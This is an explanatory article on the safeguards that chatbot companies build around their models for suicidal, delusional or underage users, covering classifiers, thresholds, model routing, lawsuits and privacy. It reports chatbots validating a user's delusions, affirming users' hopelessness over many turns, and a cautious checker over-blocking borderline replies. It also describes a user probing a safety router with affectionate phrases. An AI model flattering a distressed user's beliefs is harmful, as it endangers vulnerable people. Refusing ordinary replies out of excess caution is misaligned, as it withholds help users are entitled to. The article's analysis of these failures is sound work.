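# Product-level safeguards for risky chatbot conversations

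## What these safeguards are and why companies built them

A product-level safeguard is a protection that a company builds into the service around a chatbot model, separate from the model's own replies. Examples include a program that scans messages for signs of suicide risk, a button that opens a crisis line, a notice after hours of chat, an estimate of the user's age, and a parent's control panel. These safeguards are meant for conversations that are risky because the user is suicidal, delusional, dependent on the chatbot, abusive, or under age. Companies introduced most of them in 2025 and 2026, after bereaved families sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters.

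Laws in California and New York now require operators, the companies that make chatbots available to users, to provide several of these protections. The laws mainly target companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The legal definitions vary, and some are broad enough to include general assistants such as ChatGPT.

### One message through the service

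Suppose a fifteen-year-old writes to a chatbot late at night that she sees no point in going on. Her message passes through several components, only one of which is the model. Companies arrange them differently and few services have all of them, but a full set would work roughly like this:

1. The service checks her account. It may hold a birth date she typed in, an age inferred from her behaviour, a link to a parent's account and a count of the minutes she has spent chatting. These facts determine which rules apply to her.
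2. A classifier, a program that scores a message, conversation or account for some property, scores her message for suicide risk.
3. A router picks the model that will answer. A high score can send the message to a different model from the usual one.
4. The model writes a reply.
5. Another classifier scores the reply, and the service can block it before she sees it.
6. The app displays the reply and can add things the model never wrote, such as a crisis-line button or a suggestion to take a break. It can also close the text box.
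7. Trained staff may read the conversation afterwards and decide whether to do more.

Everything here except the fourth step lies outside the model's reply. A rough test for borderline cases is whether the protection would still work if the model wrote something terrible. A button that the app adds passes this test, but the crisis referral that ChatGPT used in the summer of 2025 does not. OpenAI explained in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT pointed Americans to 988, the national suicide and crisis line, and that this logic was "built into model behavior." The model had learned to write the referral and could fail to write it. Other safeguards need both the model and the app. When a chatbot ends a conversation, the model may decide to end it while the app locks it.

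### Signal, decision, action, undo

Most product-level safeguards follow the same four steps. The service picks up a signal, a rule or a person determines whether the signal is strong enough, the service acts, and somebody can reverse the action if it was a mistake. The last step is the easiest for companies to leave out.

| Safeguard | Signal | Decision | Action | Way to undo a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
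| Break reminder | Length of the session | A fixed limit | A notice on the screen | The user dismisses it |
| Age prediction | The account's behaviour | A score above or below a set value | Teenage settings | The user proves their age |
| Alert to a parent | Signs of acute distress | A score, sometimes followed by human review | A message to the parent | None in full: nobody can unsend the news |
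| Review of threats to others, as OpenAI described it in 2025 | Signs of a plan to hurt someone | A small trained team | A ban, or a referral to police | OpenAI's post gives none |

The decision usually depends on a threshold, the score above which a classifier's result triggers an action. Suppose a service handles 1,000 conversations, ten of which involve a user in real danger. At one threshold, the classifier flags 30 conversations, eight of them correctly. The other 22 are false positives, and the two dangerous conversations it missed are false negatives. If the company lowers the threshold until the classifier catches all ten, it may flag 100 conversations, and 90 people will get a safeguard they did not need. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better classifier.

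The right threshold depends on the action. If the score is an accurate probability *p* that the danger is real, acting makes sense when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, where *M* is the harm that the action would prevent in a real case and *F* is the harm that it does in a false one. The threshold is therefore *F* / (*F* + *M*). A crisis-line button on the screen does almost no harm to a user who is fine, so a chance of a few per cent can justify it. A police visit, or an alert to a parent who is part of the problem, can do serious damage, which is the argument for a higher threshold and for human review first. Although nobody can measure *M* and *F* precisely, and classifier scores are often poor probabilities, the formula shows why different safeguards need different thresholds.

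### The deaths behind the lawsuits

Three cases did much to bring about these safeguards. Most of what the public knows about the cases comes from complaints, which give one side's account.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversation with Character.AI's bots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports her allegations that the company had no proper measures to stop the relationship from drawing her son away from his family and did not respond adequately when he wrote about self-harm. In May 2025 a federal court let her claims of defective design and failure to warn go forward but left open whether a chatbot is a "product", according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate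 Product Liability Claims*, a defence lawyers' guide.

No court went further than that. In January 2026 the parties told the Florida court that they had reached a "mediated settlement in principle", according to the filing quoted in Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*. The defendants settled four other families' suits at the same time, and the terms are not public. The case is over, and the claim that the product contributed to the death remains an allegation. Character.AI entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and is looking for a buyer, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

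Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents' complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), includes claims of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. According to Fortune (2025), the parents allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but that the service did not end them.

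*ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, a newsletter piece by the public defender Orlins that is firmly on the family's side, reports from the complaint that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. If these figures are right, even a 90% threshold would have triggered an action 23 times.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 answer, it said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also blamed his "misuse" of the product, citing terms that forbid asking for advice on self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called this answer "disturbing", according to Thubron's *OpenAI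 blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. The chat logs are under seal, so outsiders cannot check either side's reading of them. Both sides accept that Adam discussed suicide with ChatGPT, and their accounts of the safeguards are compatible, because a service can detect danger many times and give the same referral a hundred times without ever taking stronger action.

According to Orlins, OpenAI also pointed out that Adam was under 18 and had no parental consent. That may help OpenAI in court, but an age rule doesn't work as a safeguard if the service can't tell who is underage.

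Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Both estates allege that ChatGPT fed the delusions behind the killing, in part by validating his belief that she was spying on him. A bank acting for Adams's estate sued in California state court, and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court in December 2025. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that on 13 April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss the federal suit as a duplicate of the state one, so both can go ahead. He did not rule on what caused the deaths.

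In February, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined the Raine suit and the Adams estate's suit in one group with ten others, over the objection of both sets of plaintiffs, and paused all twelve until a trial judge took over. That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported. The group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is again whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, which applies to products, a family must prove that the design was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

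This legal background helps explain why the suits focus so much on missing safeguards. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act has long protected internet companies from liability for what other people publish on their platforms. Mondaq's guide explains that in the social media cases, courts applied that protection to claims about content but not to claims about a platform's own design. A family therefore has a stronger case when it sues over a missing shut-off or warning than when it sues over what a chatbot said.

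Lawsuits have continued despite the newer safeguards. One of the latest concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services after the boy wrote about suicide. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and that eight more states followed on 14 October. The eight states mainly allege that the company made unfounded safety claims, and also that it took too little care to find out which users are children.

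### Why training the model was not enough

On 26 August 2025, the month the Raines sued, OpenAI published an account of ChatGPT's protections and their weak points. The company said it had planned to write later, but "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important to share more now. Most importantly, it admitted that the safeguards worked more reliably in short, common exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might correctly name a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned intent, but give an answer that broke its own rules after many messages over a long period.

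Failures in long conversations are especially concerning because the users most at risk may well be the ones who talk longest. A model bases each reply on the conversation so far as well as its training, so after several hundred messages, a lot of text the user has shaped influences the next reply. Safeguards outside the model can avoid this weakness. A classifier can score message 900 by itself, just as it scored message one. A timer becomes more likely to act as the session goes on, and a crisis-line button does not depend on the mood of the conversation.

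That is a reason to add outside protections, but it doesn't show that they work. In the same post, OpenAI acknowledged that some content had slipped past its blocks, usually because a classifier underestimated how severe it was. A classifier that checks one message at a time can also miss a danger that is clear only across a week of chats. Giving it more of the conversation helps, but makes its task harder.

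### How many minors use chatbots

Nearly a third of American teenagers say they use chatbots every day, according to a December 2025 Pew Research Center study that Duffy cites. Duffy adds that 16% "of those teens" do so several times a day or almost constantly. That could mean 16% of all teenagers, or about one in six, or 16% of the daily users, which would be about one in twenty teenagers.

Children and teenagers use chatbots for homework, personal advice, emotional support and everyday decisions, according to *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem* (Ortutay, 2025), which doesn't give a share for each. The plaintiffs' petition in the San Francisco cases quotes an earlier Pew finding that the share of teenagers using ChatGPT for schoolwork doubled between 2023 and 2024. This mix of uses makes safeguards hard to design, since a teenager may ask about algebra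 and loneliness from the same account. A ban on minors would take away homework help too, while a filter that looks only for companion apps would miss a conversation about loneliness on a chatbot also used for homework.

### Main safeguards and laws, 2025 to 2026

- August 2025: Anthropic lets some of its Claude models end abusive conversations.
- August 2025: OpenAI confirms that ChatGPT suggests breaks during very long sessions.
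- September 2025: OpenAI announces parental controls, alerts to parents and the routing of distressed users to other models.
- September 2025: Meta blocks its chatbots from discussing self-harm with teenagers.
- 11 September 2025: the US Federal Trade Commission announces its inquiry into companion chatbots.
- October 2025: California enacts Senate Bill 243, the first of its two companion-chatbot laws.
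- October 2025: Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for users under 18.
- November 2025: New York's law on AI companions takes effect.
- January 2026: Senate Bill 243 takes effect.
- January 2026: OpenAI begins to roll out age prediction in ChatGPT.
- By late 2026: California has a second companion-chatbot law.

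## How a system detects a risky conversation

A service first decides whether to score one message, the whole conversation so far, or several conversations from the same account. Scoring more text can reveal more, but it also means processing more of what the user wrote in private.

### What a classifier returns

One example is the free classifier that OpenAI offers outside developers. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, it takes text or images and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, plus a yes or no for each category and for the input as a whole. Three categories concern self-harm: content that promotes or depicts it, statements of the speaker's own intent, and instructions for it. A memoir about recovery might score high for depiction and low for intent, while a message announcing a plan for tonight should score high for intent. The scores in the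 complaint over Adam Raine's death are also confidence levels, and Tech Policy Press reports that they cover images as well as text.

OpenAI tells developers to treat these scores as signals rather than automatic decisions to block. A careful refusal can trigger a flag just because it discusses a harmful subject. OpenAI also keeps upgrading the underlying model, so developers may need to recalibrate thresholds they based on older scores.

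According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), ChatGPT's detection uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. These tools analyse users' behaviour as well as their words.

To set a threshold, a company needs messages that people, ideally clinicians, have already labelled as risky or harmless. It runs the classifier on them, counts the missed cases and false alarms at each possible threshold, and picks the threshold whose errors are most tolerable for the action it triggers. The labels record whether a message expresses danger, which is much easier to establish than whether the writer will act on it. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) notes that clinicians detect psychiatric crises only slightly better than chance, yet the two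 clinicians who labelled the study's messages agreed almost perfectly.

### How common risky conversations are

A classifier's usefulness depends heavily on how rare the danger is. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the best-known estimates. The last column below applies them to the 900 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

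| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week, out of 900 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.35 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 630,000 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.35 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

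OpenAI called these figures an initial analysis, gave no margin of error, and warned that they could change materially as its definitions, its methods and its users' behaviour changed. The figures also depend on what people choose to write, so they leave out anyone who hides suicidal thoughts from ChatGPT. Hawaii Public Radio's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), an NPR story from August, still used the 0.15% estimate.

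### Why most flags can be wrong

The error rates in the following example don't describe any real product. Suppose a service receives one million messages, and 0.05% of them show suicidal thinking. Its classifier catches 95% of those messages and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thinking | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| No suicidal thinking | about 5,000 | about 994,500 | 999,500 |

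Only about 9% of the classifier's flags are correct. It wrongly flags just 0.5% of harmless messages, but there are about 2,000 harmless messages for every suicidal one, which means about 10 false flags for each suicidal message. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

This error rate is tolerable if the system responds by displaying a hotline button. The button appears for about 5,000 harmless messages, where the user can ignore it, and for 475 messages from people who may need it. Under the break-even formula, when 9% of flags are correct, an action is worthwhile if it prevents at least ten or eleven times as much harm in a real case as it causes in a false one, and a button easily meets that standard.

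Alerting a relative may not be justified, because eleven of every twelve alerts would be false. A false alert, such as one triggered by a song lyric, can start a family crisis, and a relative who has received several may ignore a real one.

False flags also accumulate for individual users. If the errors are independent, someone who sends 200 ordinary messages has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. A system that responds with a hotline button would occasionally show users an irrelevant notice, while one that automatically alerts a relative would eventually do so by mistake for most heavy users.

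To make half the flags correct without missing more real cases, the company would have to cut the false-flag rate from 0.5% to under 0.05%. Adding a second check is often more practical. Suppose a reviewer or a stricter program examines only the flagged messages and keeps 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones. That leaves about 428 real cases and 250 false ones, so 63% of the final flags are correct. But the service now misses 72 of the 500 suicidal messages, up from 25. This trade-off helps explain why OpenAI has people review cases before it takes its most intrusive actions, such as reporting to the police.

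The same arithmetic shows why prevalence is hard to measure. If the company simply counted this classifier's flags, it would conclude that 0.55% of messages showed suicidal thinking, eleven times the true share.

### Error rates in tests and in a live service

Nelson and colleagues tested a filter from Verily, a health technology company, on 1,800 simulated messages, half of them crises. The filter caught 99.0% of the crisis messages and passed 99.2% of the others. On a second set of 794 messages, it caught 98.2% of the crises but passed only 85.9% of the harmless messages. If 0.05% of ChatGPT messages were crises, the filter would raise about 16 false flags for every correct one at the first set's error rates, and nearly 290 at the second set's.

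OpenAI's free classifier had the opposite trade-off on the first set, raising one false alarm in 900 harmless messages but missing 523 of the 900 crises. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the crises included abuse, neglect and psychosis, which the classifier's categories don't cover in the same way. Eight of the nine researchers worked for Verily and owned shares in it. The test was probably easier than real use, since 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger directly and the filter scored each message alone.

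Ash, a chatbot that the company Slingshot AI built for mental health support, uses a two-stage classifier to detect risk in real conversations. A fast program flags any message that might be relevant, and then a slower language model checks the flagged messages more strictly. If the model confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns.

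*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited this arrangement on 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. The researchers ran a separate language model four times on each conversation. Clinicians then read the conversations that this model had flagged but Ash's classifier had not, and confirmed that 80 of them were about suicide or self-harm. Even if all of the classifier's detections were right, it caught at most 85% of the real cases among the conversations that went through this check.

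In 77 of the 80 missed cases, however, the chatbot itself had given crisis resources, so the model usually made up for the outside safeguard's failure. Since the usual argument for outside safeguards is that they work when the model fails, this is a good reason to have both. The other three users, who had all discussed self-harm without suicidal intent, got no crisis resources in that conversation.

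The audit also shows how staff time can set a threshold. In the September 2025 batch, one flag in four runs was enough to send a conversation to the clinicians, and 231 of the 276 they read were false alarms. The clinicians couldn't keep up, so for the December batch the researchers required three flags in four runs, which left 68 conversations to read, 33 of them false alarms.

As a further check, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing which ones the programs had flagged. They found six real cases. The auditing model had flagged all six, along with five harmless conversations, so just over half of its flags were correct. Six cases are too few to establish what share of real cases the model catches, and the true share could be as low as 54%. Four of the study's six authors work for Slingshot.

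### How much caution costs

A company can set its system to treat uncertain cases as risky. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) measured the downside of this policy in an experimental checker for chatbot replies. A language model answers factual questions about the conversation, and fixed rules then determine whether the reply is acceptable. If the model's answers don't establish whether there is a crisis, the checker treats the conversation as one. Its rate of false crisis alarms was 48.1%, compared with 28.4% for a language model that applied the same rules directly.

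The team also tried the checker on 500 borderline prompts from a test of excessive caution. After a revision, the checker blocked 16% of replies, up from 6%. Most of the 50 extra blocks came from new wording in the factual questions, and only six came from the clinicians' changes to the rules. So a company can accidentally make its system much stricter without changing the threshold. The two clinicians on the team saw these drawbacks and chose to keep the cautious setting.

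Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses a broad definition of risk to trigger a mild response. Its classifier is a small AI model that scans active conversations on Claude.ai. Anthropic says the classifier flags possible suicidal thoughts and fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. The company's published protocol also includes users who ask how to help someone else in distress. In each case, the user sees a banner with crisis resources. OpenAI's developer tool scores depiction and intent separately, whereas Anthropic shows the same banner for a novelist's scene and a personal confession. This makes sense for a banner, which a novelist can ignore, but the same flag would be a poor basis for calling anyone's family.

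Anthropic has not published the classifier's error rates with these descriptions. The high scores it reports, such as appropriate responses to 98.6% of clearly risky single requests for Claude Opus 4.5, measure the model's replies rather than the classifier's accuracy. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, found in its testing that Claude provides crisis resources when users signal self-harm, but the group advises teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support because it often misjudges when to inform, listen or refer someone elsewhere.

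### Danger that no single message reveals

People often disclose suicidal thoughts indirectly. *TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) tested whether chatbots notice these disclosures. It first gave three openly available mental health chatbots 50 direct prompts about suicide, and the chatbots provided suitable crisis resources for 85% to 92% of them. Then another language model played patients with different conditions and temperaments. A search program tried many possible turns in each conversation and pursued those most likely to lead to a bad outcome.

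All three chatbots failed when the simulated patient revealed suicidal thoughts indirectly over several messages. The researchers found 67 distinct paths to failure, 15 of which involved a missed crisis. Typical missed warning signs included "I wonder if anyone would notice if I disappeared" and euphemisms such as "I'm ready to go home." After repeated messages about distress, the chatbots also tended to treat a worsening crisis as no different from what came before. The most common failure, which accounted for 19 paths, was a spiral in which the chatbot kept affirming the user's hopelessness. Each reply seemed kind when read alone, so a program that scored replies one at a time could easily miss the pattern.

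These numbers don't measure how often real conversations fail, because the search was designed to find failures. The researchers tested small chatbots on simulated patients, without a commercial service's safeguards. The program that identified failures was right in 82% of the cases it flagged as missed crises, and it found 74% of the actual missed crises. Still, all six models that the team used for replication also missed indirect signals.

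Ash's live classifier had a similar weakness. One user had explained a private code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and levels of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not react because the messages contained nothing explicit, but the chatbot recognised the code and gave crisis resources. Chandra and colleagues recommend combining signals across messages and lowering the threshold for users whose history suggests higher risk.

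### Safety summaries

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced a version of that idea called safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them when a conversation contains signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. If a later conversation raises a serious safety concern, ChatGPT can take the note into account and answer more carefully. It may then withhold details or steer the user towards help, even when the question would seem innocent on its own.

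This history is valuable because a flag is more likely to be correct in a group where suicidal thinking is more common. If 5% of messages from users with a recent warning sign showed suicidal thinking, instead of 0.05%, the illustrative classifier would flag 475 out of 10,000 of their messages correctly and about 48 wrongly. About ten in eleven of its flags would be right, up from one in twelve at the lower rate.

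OpenAI keeps the summaries "only for a limited time" but doesn't specify how long. It says they are not for personalisation or long-term memory. Mental health experts advised on when to create a summary, how much of the past to include and how long the model should consider it. The announcement doesn't mention a way for users to read or correct a summary, which would matter if a summary wrongly recorded a short story as a confession.

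The company reported these gains in safe responses:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The gains within a single conversation probably came more from retraining, which OpenAI did at the same time, because the summaries are meant to carry facts between conversations. OpenAI did not report starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%.

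The tests measured how often the model gave the intended reply in difficult conversations OpenAI designed to resemble high-risk situations. They did not measure how often the system detects danger among real users, how many people get an unwarranted summary, or whether anyone was safer afterwards. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is more worrying because an error in a summary can affect the next conversation. OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the summaries, which suggests that the extra caution rarely makes harmless chats worse.

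### The privacy dispute

Every form of detection described here requires a company to process conversations that users may think of as private. Many people learned this from OpenAI's August 2025 post about its safeguards, which also disclosed that people review threats to others and may refer them to the police. Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that people were "incensed". *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*, from the German technology site heise online, concluded that the company was apparently always reading along.

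Detection can intrude on users' privacy in two ways. Software may score everyone's messages, while staff read only the conversations flagged by the software or another source. The second intrusion is larger than it sounds because, when danger is rare, most of the flagged conversations may come from people who pose no danger (the base-rate problem). Users who know about this monitoring may also stop confiding in the chatbot, and the system then loses the signals it depends on.

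OpenAI replies that reviewers have limited access to user information, work within secure systems and are bound by confidentiality. It argues that people need to read the surrounding conversation because automated systems can miss intent and nuance. In August 2025 it said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. These measures protect against misuse of the conversations but do not let users refuse the scanning. OpenAI offers a more private form of safety processing, but only to eligible business customers and developers. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* reports that it excludes ChatGPT's free and paid consumer plans.

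The case for scanning conversations is that they may contain the only evidence that a user is in danger. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025 after confiding for months in a ChatGPT therapist called Harry. Hawaii Public Radio reports that her parents, her closest friend and her human therapist did not know how serious her condition was. Months after her death, the friend found the conversations on Rottenberg's laptop. Automatic scanning that only displays a hotline could reach someone in her position without a stranger reading her messages. Alerting a person who could step in would involve a much greater loss of privacy and require far stronger evidence than a single flag.

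## Switching a sensitive conversation to a different model

A service that detects distress can continue the conversation with a different model. OpenAI began doing this in ChatGPT in September 2025. Switching models intrudes less on privacy than having a person review the conversation or alerting a relative, because nobody else learns about the conversation, but OpenAI's change still infuriated many paying users.

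### How the safety router worked

Since the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT had used a router to send simple questions to a fast chat model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the router would soon respond to signs of acute distress too, "regardless of which model a person first selected."

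Suppose a subscriber has picked GPT-4o, an older model that many users loved for its warmth, and is chatting about a film when she writes that she can't see a reason to wake up tomorrow. The system flags the message, and the router passes it to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI prepared for such topics. The answer appears in the same chat. If her next message is about the film again, GPT-4o should answer it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 27 September that the system switches models for individual messages, that each switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked. The programmer Willison (2025) reproduced Turley's statement on his blog.

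OpenAI chose reasoning models because in its tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate. It trains them using deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of the safety rules and how to reason about them before it replies. This may help when a user is distressed, because a reasoning model can first connect an innocent-looking question to something the user wrote an hour earlier, and then work out which rule applies. A chat model starts writing its answer immediately, and a sympathetic opening can make the rest of the reply more likely to agree with the user. However, a person in crisis has to wait longer for a reasoning model's answer.

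According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, an update on 3 October made GPT-5 Instant, the fast default model, as good as GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning model, at handling messages that showed signs of distress. The router then began sending these messages to Instant, which answered sooner, if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting. OpenAI had first justified the router by the benefits of reasoning, but within about a month it was relying on a fast model with better training.

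### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI published its main results on 27 October, in the post that estimated how common risky conversations are. Most of these results compare the default model of 15 August with the retrained version of 3 October. Clinicians also compared the retrained version with GPT-4o.

| Measure | Psychosis, mania and delusions | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
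|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in faulty replies in live use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in faulty replies compared with GPT-4o, as clinicians judged them | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Acceptable replies in automated test, August version | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Acceptable replies in automated test, October version | 92% | 91% | 97% |

Each automated test used more than 1,000 difficult conversations and judged replies by OpenAI's own definitions of good behaviour. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which used language models as graders, also reports more specific scores for self-harm. The share of acceptable replies rose from 87.4% to 93.3% when users expressed intent to harm themselves, and from 80.5% to 89.0% when they asked for instructions.

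The large gains in the other two categories should be discounted somewhat. OpenAI built those tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August version started at a disadvantage. A different model would tend to score better on those cases even if it were no better overall. In the test for psychosis and mania, faulty replies fell from 73% to 8%, a relative drop of 89%, but OpenAI estimated a drop of only 65% in live use. The low starting scores don't mean that ChatGPT mishandled 73% of ordinary conversations about mental health.

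The clinicians' ratings depend less on automated grading and show smaller gains, though the comparison was with a different model. Psychiatrists and psychologists assessed more than 1,800 replies and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable. OpenAI reported the percentage reductions in faulty replies but not the starting rates, so readers can't tell how many faulty replies remained.

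None of these comparisons measures the router's effect. The clinicians' comparison with GPT-4o comes closest, because a GPT-4o user whose message was routed to Instant switched between roughly the same two models. But the benefit of routing also depends on how often the router detects the danger. If it caught 80% of suicidal messages and the new model gave 52% fewer faulty replies to them, faulty replies would fall by about 42% overall (0.80 × 0.52), assuming that the caught and missed messages were equally difficult to answer well.

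The live-use figure for suicide may include some effect from the router, since OpenAI credited both the improved model and "additional safeguards" without separating their effects. In its October documents, OpenAI didn't report how many messages the router switched, how many dangerous ones it missed, or how many harmless ones it switched by mistake. The documents also contain no scores for GPT-5 Thinking, so outsiders can't check the claim that Instant had caught up with it.

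The one public test of the router that drew attention came from a user, Lex (2025), whose *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT and technical data showing which model had replied. The selected model answered when Lex wrote "Distil that last reply for me", but a model labelled gpt-5-chat-safety answered when Lex used a pet name for the chatbot and wrote "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me". Another affectionate message with no hint of distress also triggered the switch.

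These examples show that the router sometimes switched harmless messages, but 48 exchanges from one user can't establish how often it did so, or how often it missed dangerous ones. The contrasting pair is suggestive but not conclusive, because the two requests differed in both praise and the pet name, and the earlier conversation may have affected the result. Lex concluded that OpenAI was policing emotional relationships with the chatbot. OpenAI did treat emotional reliance as a risk, but defined it as attachment that harms a person's other relationships, wellbeing or obligations, and thanking a chatbot by name is very weak evidence of such attachment.

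### Why GPT-4o's users protested

The people most upset by the router had already lost their preferred model once. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and had restored it for all paying users by 12 August. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the backlash, found that some users saw choosing their model as a matter of principle. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." In late September, users discovered that a different model could answer even when they had picked GPT-4o.

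Part of the anger was about secrecy. OpenAI had announced in advance that it would switch models in cases of "acute distress", but Turley's statement covered "sensitive and emotional topics". The Decoder pointed out that this description was much broader, and heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be. ChatGPT displayed no notice when it switched. It would identify the model if asked, but users would only think to ask if they already suspected a switch.

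Paying adults also objected when the router overruled their choice of model. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*, Nield quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and called the model menu "basically UI theater". Users could not turn the router off, which Nield compared to watching television with the parental controls locked on and no children in the house. The objection is strongest for harmless messages, where the user loses the chosen model and gains nothing. It is weaker for someone in acute danger, who may not have had a crisis in mind when choosing GPT-4o.

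The change of tone is harder to dismiss on safety grounds, because someone who has just confided something painful may take a reply in a noticeably different voice as rejection. If that person stops talking or moves to a chatbot with weaker safeguards, the switch could do harm even when the reply is better. In the OpenAI forum post *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a user reported that ChatGPT stayed on the stricter model whatever they did. That conflicts with Turley's account of temporary switches, unless the earlier messages kept triggering the router.

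*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested whether the newer models were colder. The researchers ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and an automated judge scored the replies out of 10. Empathy scores were almost the same, at 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini was better at recognizing crises, scoring 9.20 compared with 8.41 for GPT-4o. In a scenario about a child who self-harmed, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 during the early disclosures, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was worse at avoiding inappropriate advice, especially in a conversation about panic attacks, where it scored 7.64 and GPT-4o scored 9.68.

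These results support OpenAI's reluctance to let GPT-4o handle a crisis. They don't settle the complaint about tone, because each conversation used the same model throughout. A judge can rate two models as equally empathetic even if they sound different. Testing the complaint would require switching models mid-conversation and measuring whether users kept talking, felt understood or sought help. GPT-5-mini was also not the model OpenAI had said it would route sensitive conversations to.

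The protest continued under the hashtag #keep4o. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts that used the hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts clear enough to classify, 7.9% were mainly about routing, safety mechanisms and other changes to how the model behaved. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship. A hashtag attracts people who already agree with it, so these percentages describe the campaign rather than ChatGPT's users as a whole. They also don't measure how many people received a safer answer because of the router, since most of those people would never have known.

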